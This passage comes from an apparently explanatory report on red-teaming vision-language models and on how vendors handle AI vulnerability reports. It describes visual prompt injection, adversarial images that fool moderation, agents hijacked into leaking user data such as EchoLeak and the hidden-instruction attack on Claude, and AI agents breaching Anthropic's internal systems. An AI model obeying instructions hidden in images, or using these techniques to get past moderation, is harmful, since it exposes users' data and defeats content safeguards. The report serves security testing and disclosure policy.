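| Visual prompt injection | An agent that obeys text in an image | Vendor staff, security companies, competition entrants | The whole product, including its tools | For agents, yes, but vendors rarely report images separately |
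| Adversarial perturbation | A wrong description of the picture | Mostly academic researchers | Black-box access and open surrogate models | Apparently not |

A November 2024 OpenAI paper on external red-teaming describes how the company works with outside testers. OpenAI chooses people whose expertise matches the expected risks, decides which version of the model they will see, gives them instructions and a way to record results, and sorts what they find. It then tries to turn the findings into automated tests that it can repeat on later models. Giving testers an early version leaves the vendor more time to fix problems, but some of their findings may no longer apply at release, and the finished product may have faults they never saw.

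*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel et al., 2025) describes a multimodal model tested by Microsoft's red team. The model usually refused to help with illegal activity when testers typed the request, but often complied when they placed the instructions over a picture. This attack required no calculation, and one of the paper's general lessons is that testers don't need gradients to break an AI system. The paper recommends trying simple methods first, because real attackers do.

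This advice helps to explain why tests with adversarial perturbations haven't become routine. It made sense when such images required expertise to make and seldom worked on closed models, but both conditions have changed. The cost of computing is no longer a serious reason to omit these tests. Nie and colleagues needed about 245 seconds on one consumer graphics card to make an O-Attack image, so a vendor could prepare 1,000 test images in under three days and reuse them on every new version. A faster setting took 86 seconds per image and still succeeded 71.7% of the time on six commercial models.

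Prompt injection has received much more attention since models began to act on users' behalf. In a 2025 public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with support from the UK AI Security Institute, participants made about 1.8 million attempts to make AI agents break their rules. More than 60,000 attempts, roughly 3%, succeeded. Companies also hire outsiders to audit specific products. Trail of Bits audited Perplexity's Comet browser and found four prompt injection techniques that could have sent a user's private Gmail data to an attacker. Unlike a test of the model alone, such an audit shows what a misled model can do with its tools.

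### What NIST, OWASP and government institutes recommend

NIST (2025) provides a common vocabulary in its taxonomy of attacks on AI. It classes adversarial perturbations as "evasion" and covers them in a chapter on predictive AI, such as image classifiers, while prompt injection is in a separate chapter on generative AI. A transfer attack on a multimodal model uses evasion against a generative model, so a tester who consults only the generative chapter could miss it. NIST also warns that combining text and images does not by itself make a model more robust. The taxonomy doesn't set a maximum acceptable success rate for attacks.

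OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common software risks, covers images more directly. Its 2025 list for language model applications puts prompt injection first and includes the case of an instruction hidden in an image that accompanies harmless text. Its 2026 list, for agents, starts with "agent goal hijack", in which an attacker redirects an agent's goal. A picture containing commands fits that entry well, but the agent list has no obvious place for a picture that contains no instruction and makes a moderator see a kitchen instead of violence.

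Government institutes have offered advice on injection, though mostly for text. In January 2025, the US institute now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack hijacked it 11% of the time, and new attacks designed for that model succeeded 81% of the time. When the testers repeated each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The institute recommended that evaluators keep adapting their attacks and measure success over repeated attempts. Results for transfer attacks on images support the same advice.

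### From discovery to repair

If a researcher alters a receipt so that a model reads 900 dollars as 90, the vendor may need more than the image to reproduce the error. Nie and colleagues recommend keeping the original and target pictures, the captions, the random seeds, the model version, the settings and the raw replies. Even with all of these, a later test may give a different result because the vendor has updated the service. Nie and colleagues also reached the closed models through OpenRouter, which would have to be ruled out as a source of the error.

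A weakness that appears only on some attempts is harder to reproduce. An image that works on one attempt in ten has a 59% chance of failing five times in a row (0.9⁵), so an engineer who stops after five attempts will often dismiss a real weakness. A useful report gives the number of attempts and successes, and includes unaltered pictures for comparison.

The engineer then has to decide whether the problem should be fixed by the team responsible for resizing, input filters, model training or the product's permissions. Adding a confirmation request may be the quickest fix, but the model would still misread the receipt.

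After a fix, the vendor has to test more than the reported image, because training on known failures may leave the underlying weakness in place. It can hold back some images from training, test on those, and then try a different attack. It also needs to check that the fix hasn't made the model worse at reading ordinary small print.

### Why the software model fits badly

In ordinary software, a programmer can usually find the faulty line behind a flaw, fix it and release a new version. The flaw receives a number in a public list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so anyone running the old version can look it up and install the patch.

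Some AI flaws fit the CVE system. In June 2025, Microsoft assigned a CVE number to EchoLeak, a flaw that could let a crafted email make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's data without the user clicking anything. The affected product and the potential harm were both clear, and Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers.

Such an entry is much harder to write for O-Attack. The weakness lies in how billions of numbers jointly represent pictures, so nobody can point to a faulty line of code. Retraining changes the model's behaviour everywhere, including where customers were happy with it. It may also only reduce the problem. If a new version cuts the attack's success rate from 77% to 30%, engineers might disagree about whether the flaw is fixed. Customers who stay on an older version for stability don't get the improvement.

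*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) attributes much of the difficulty to the probabilistic nature of AI systems and to flaws that often fall outside traditional threat models. Its survey of 264 vendors found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI risks. Vendors generally accepted reports about data access and model theft but often excluded jailbreaks and false answers.

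Even a vendor with a well-staffed programme can misclassify a report. In October 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger told Anthropic how hidden instructions could make Claude send a user's files to an attacker's account. Anthropic first closed the report as a model safety issue outside the programme's scope, but later confirmed that such data leaks were in scope and that it had closed the report by mistake. The attack began with the model following hidden instructions and ended in a conventional data leak, so it could be classed as either a model safety issue or a security vulnerability.

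### How Microsoft rates an altered image

Microsoft has tried longer than most to fit such flaws into its existing process for security reports. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote a supplement to the company's "bug bar", the guide its engineers use to sort those reports. Microsoft (2023) later announced a severity classification for AI systems, intended to give outside researchers and its own engineers a common framework. The classification includes "input perturbation", defined as altering a valid input so that the model produces an incorrect output. Its example is an image that a classifier gets wrong.

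The rating depends on what the wrong output leads to. As the classification stood in November 2024, Microsoft used these levels for both perturbations and prompt injection:

| What the attacker can do | Rating |
|---|---|
| Steal another user's data or act with that user's privileges, without any action by the user | Critical |
| Do the same, but only if the user takes some action, such as a click | Important |
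| Influence or manipulate the output, with no such effect | Content-related issue, assessed separately |

If the attack that stole calendar entries had targeted a Microsoft product, Microsoft would probably have rated it Important, because the user had to upload the picture. An altered photo that makes an agent buy the wrong product might also qualify, since the agent spends money on the user's behalf. But an image that evades a moderation model would count as a content-related issue, which Microsoft assesses under its responsible AI principles instead of giving it a security severity.

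Microsoft's classification rates training-data poisoning as Critical if the model makes decisions that affect other users. Poisoning a moderation model so that it approves a violent picture is therefore a critical vulnerability, but getting the same picture approved by altering its pixels is a content issue. The ratings differ because poisoning can affect every later decision, while a perturbation affects one image at a time. This reasoning is weaker when an attacker can alter any number of images automatically and nearly all of them pass, as in the O-Attack moderation tests.

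Microsoft can also rate the exposure of a confidential model design as more severe than a misread image. It rates the ability to infer a model's confidential architecture or weights through the service as Critical. Its example is an attacker who makes a working copy of the model, so learning only a patch size might not qualify. The classification protects the vendor's secrets more clearly than it protects a platform that relies on the model to interpret images.

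### What qualifies for a bounty

Google's rules came closest to treating perturbations as a security problem in their own right. The criteria it published in October 2023 accepted adversarial perturbations when an attacker could reliably cause a misclassification in a security control and gain from it, so an image that defeats an abuse filter might qualify. They excluded wrong outputs with no convincing route to harm, so an image that makes Gemini describe a boat as sheep would not qualify.

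In October 2025, Google opened a separate reward programme for AI products, organised by the consequences of an attack. It covers "rogue actions", in which an attack changes a victim's account or data, and the theft of sensitive information, with top rewards of 20,000 dollars before bonuses. Google handles jailbreaks and other problems with a model's output through its ordinary feedback channels instead. It argued that one-off payments are poorly suited to such problems because fixing them takes long-term work across many models and users.

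OpenAI's security bounty, launched in 2023, excludes the content of the model's answers unless it has a further security impact. But a safety bounty that OpenAI opened in March 2026 accepts cases in which an attacker's text hijacks an agent and makes it take a harmful action or leak private information, provided the attack works at least half the time. This threshold keeps engineers from spending time on flukes, but it also excludes attacks that are dangerous only in large numbers, such as the hidden-text attack by Zhao, Ji and colleagues, which had a success rate of about 4% on web pages.

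Since 2024, Anthropic has paid bounties for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get a model to answer many kinds of forbidden question. Misreading a photograph is a different kind of failure. Anthropic's handling of Rehberger's report shows that its security programme covers data leaks, but it is less clear how the company would treat an image that changes only Claude's answer.

| Vendor and rules | Misread image alone | Obeyed image text alone | Resulting data leak |
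|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security and safety bounties | No | No | Yes, subject to conditions |
| Google, 2023 criteria and 2025 programme | Only if it defeated a security control, under the 2023 criteria | No | Yes |
| Anthropic, jailbreak bounties and security programme | Not as a jailbreak | Only if it amounts to a universal jailbreak | Yes |
| Microsoft, severity classification | No security severity | No security severity | Important or Critical |

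A researcher with a transfer attack has a financial reason to find a product in which the resulting error causes a leak. Finding one can be useful because it reveals real harm. But researchers have much less financial reason to report that a model's vision is generally unreliable, even though such a report might help more deployers.

Third parties also run some bounties. 0din, a programme that Mozilla started, buys reports about weaknesses in other companies' models and rates prompt injection from low to high severity. It treats the extraction of a model's hidden instructions as a breach of confidentiality, whereas Microsoft puts this out of scope, so experienced programmes can disagree on whether the same behaviour is a vulnerability.

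### Google and the image-scaling report

Trail of Bits lists its image-scaling finding as a disclosure concerning Google Gemini, Vertex AI and Genspark. The entry gives the year, 2025, but not when each company received the report or fixed its product.

Google responded in an August 2025 statement to The Register, a technology news site. It said the behaviour was not a vulnerability in Gemini CLI's default, secure configuration, because a user would first have to declare that they trusted the input and then open the malicious file. It recommended that developers work only with files they trust and use a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can access. Google also said it would add a more explicit warning for users who turn off the safeguard.

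This is consistent with the finding that the default configuration allowed the attack, because Google meant the default of Gemini CLI itself and Trail of Bits meant the default setup for Zapier's server. A user who followed the instructions for connecting Zapier might not have realised they were giving up a safeguard.

Google's answer reasonably explains how the calendar data got out, but it addresses the finding about images much less completely. A warning about trusted tools doesn't stop a picture from changing when it is shrunk, and it applies only to Gemini CLI, one of several Google products on which the attack had worked. Google treated the report as a permissions problem, which had a quick remedy. Changing the resampling filter or showing a preview of the processed image would have dealt with the visual part.

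### Reporting a flaw that many vendors share

Transfer attacks also complicate reporting, because the finder may have to notify a dozen companies about one method. The ethics appendix to the O-Attack study doesn't mention notifying any company. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse the technique to evade moderation, and say it is meant for controlled tests of systems the tester has permission to evaluate. Their paper links to a public code repository.

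There is a good case for publishing the code, because vendors need current attacks for their tests and outside researchers need the code to check the results. The general method was already public, so holding back one version would have given limited protection. But advance notice would have let vendors test their moderation services before the code appeared, with little downside. DeepKeep gave such notice for its attack on coding assistants.

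The usual disclosure deadline doesn't easily fit reports of visual weaknesses. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder keeps a flaw private for a fixed period, often 90 days, so the vendor can release a patch. A company could replace a resampling filter in that time, but might well be unable to retrain a vision encoder. Publishing after 90 days would then reveal the weakness to attackers before customers could patch it. Waiting until every vendor had fixed the problem could take years.

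Disclosure deadlines for ordinary software flaws are getting shorter. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, explains that AI has made others more likely to find the same flaw. According to Bureau of AI's *Anthropic's 30-Day AI Vulnerability Disclosure Guide*, the change applies to flaws that Anthropic reports to other organisations from January 2027, not to flaws that outsiders report to Anthropic. It therefore sets no deadline for fixing Claude's vision.

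Even conventional software flaws, which developers can patch, can remain open for a long time when many products share a technology. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that the company Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol, the standard that also connected Gemini CLI to Zapier. Developers had fixed the five flaws that the researchers identified publicly, but many of those disclosed privately were still unfixed in late November.

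Coordinated disclosure of a weakness in the models themselves has a precedent. In April 2025, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has long passed reports of software flaws on to the affected companies, published a notice about two jailbreaks that worked on services from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others. A similar notice for a transfer attack could name the affected models, report a success rate for each and recommend immediate measures for deployers. The large AI companies could also share details through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities. This would inform members quickly, but not the smaller vendors whose models were also vulnerable to O-Attack.

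### Protection for researchers

Researchers who test a closed model can lose their accounts. Measuring how often altered violent pictures pass moderation requires uploading violent pictures, and an automated system may not distinguish a researcher from an abuser. Vendors' terms also often forbid attempts to bypass safeguards or reverse engineer the service. A researcher who depends on the same account for other work has reason to avoid this testing.

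Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed two protections for researchers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Under a legal safe harbour, a vendor would promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension, for example by letting an independent body approve researchers in advance or by offering a fair appeal. The technical part matters because a vendor can end a study by closing an account, without going to court. The proposal's main difficulty is that malicious users can also claim to be doing research, so it relies on independent review and rules about conduct.

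A second proposal, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), deals with what happens after a flaw is discovered. It calls for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that cover more than conventional security bugs, and a central body to pass reports to every company affected. This would suit transfer attacks especially well, because a researcher could submit one set of images and success rates, and the central body could find out which other models the images misled.

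Vendors and others have adopted parts of these ideas. OpenAI's safety bounty and Google's AI programme give researchers a recognised place to report harmful actions by agents. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for many other companies, published a safe harbour for good-faith AI research that its customers can adopt. For serious risks, signatories of the European code of practice go further and promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who meet certain conditions, including following the vendor's disclosure policy. That promise would probably not cover a study of lesser failures such as misread receipts.

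American law gives researchers some reassurance but no general immunity. Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal computer crime law. Companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts, and it is uncertain whether "security" covers every test of a model's perception. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a copyright exemption for research on the trustworthiness of AI, partly because many of the obstacles researchers described came from sources other than copyright law, such as companies' terms of service.

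### Cathedral and Anthropic

A dispute in October 2026, though not about vision, showed how much can depend on the wording of such promises. Cathedral, a security startup, ran AI agents against Anthropic under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers and found a way into internal business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes how the agents went through third-party software for sales, personnel and IT. They reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages, but not customers' conversations or model weights.

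Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had gained limited access but played down its importance. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, reports that the company said Cathedral had spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to a supplier's. Anthropic also said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day.

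Anthropic and Cathedral disagreed about conduct as well as severity. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic accused Cathedral of not fully following the bounty rules and of not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible, in line with good research practice. Both statements could be true, because a researcher can open very few files and still fail to report every step. A vendor needs the complete record to be sure that nothing else was exposed.

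Both parties also had something to gain from their version. Cathedral sells AI security tools to companies and government agencies, so a dramatic finding is good publicity, and Anthropic had its reputation to protect. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft report at the Washington Post's request. According to 凤凰网, he concluded that the researchers had found significant problems and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better, but he considered the risk from connected third-party software common.

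A researcher who tests a vision product may be unsure whose permission they need. An uploaded picture may pass through a deployer's website, another company's resizing service and a cloud platform before it reaches the model, and a vendor can authorise tests only on the systems it controls. Permission from Anthropic to test Claude would not necessarily cover the resizing service, even if that is where text hidden in the picture becomes visible. A clear bounty policy would name the systems it covers, explain what to do if a test reaches another company's system, and specify which records the researcher has to hand over.
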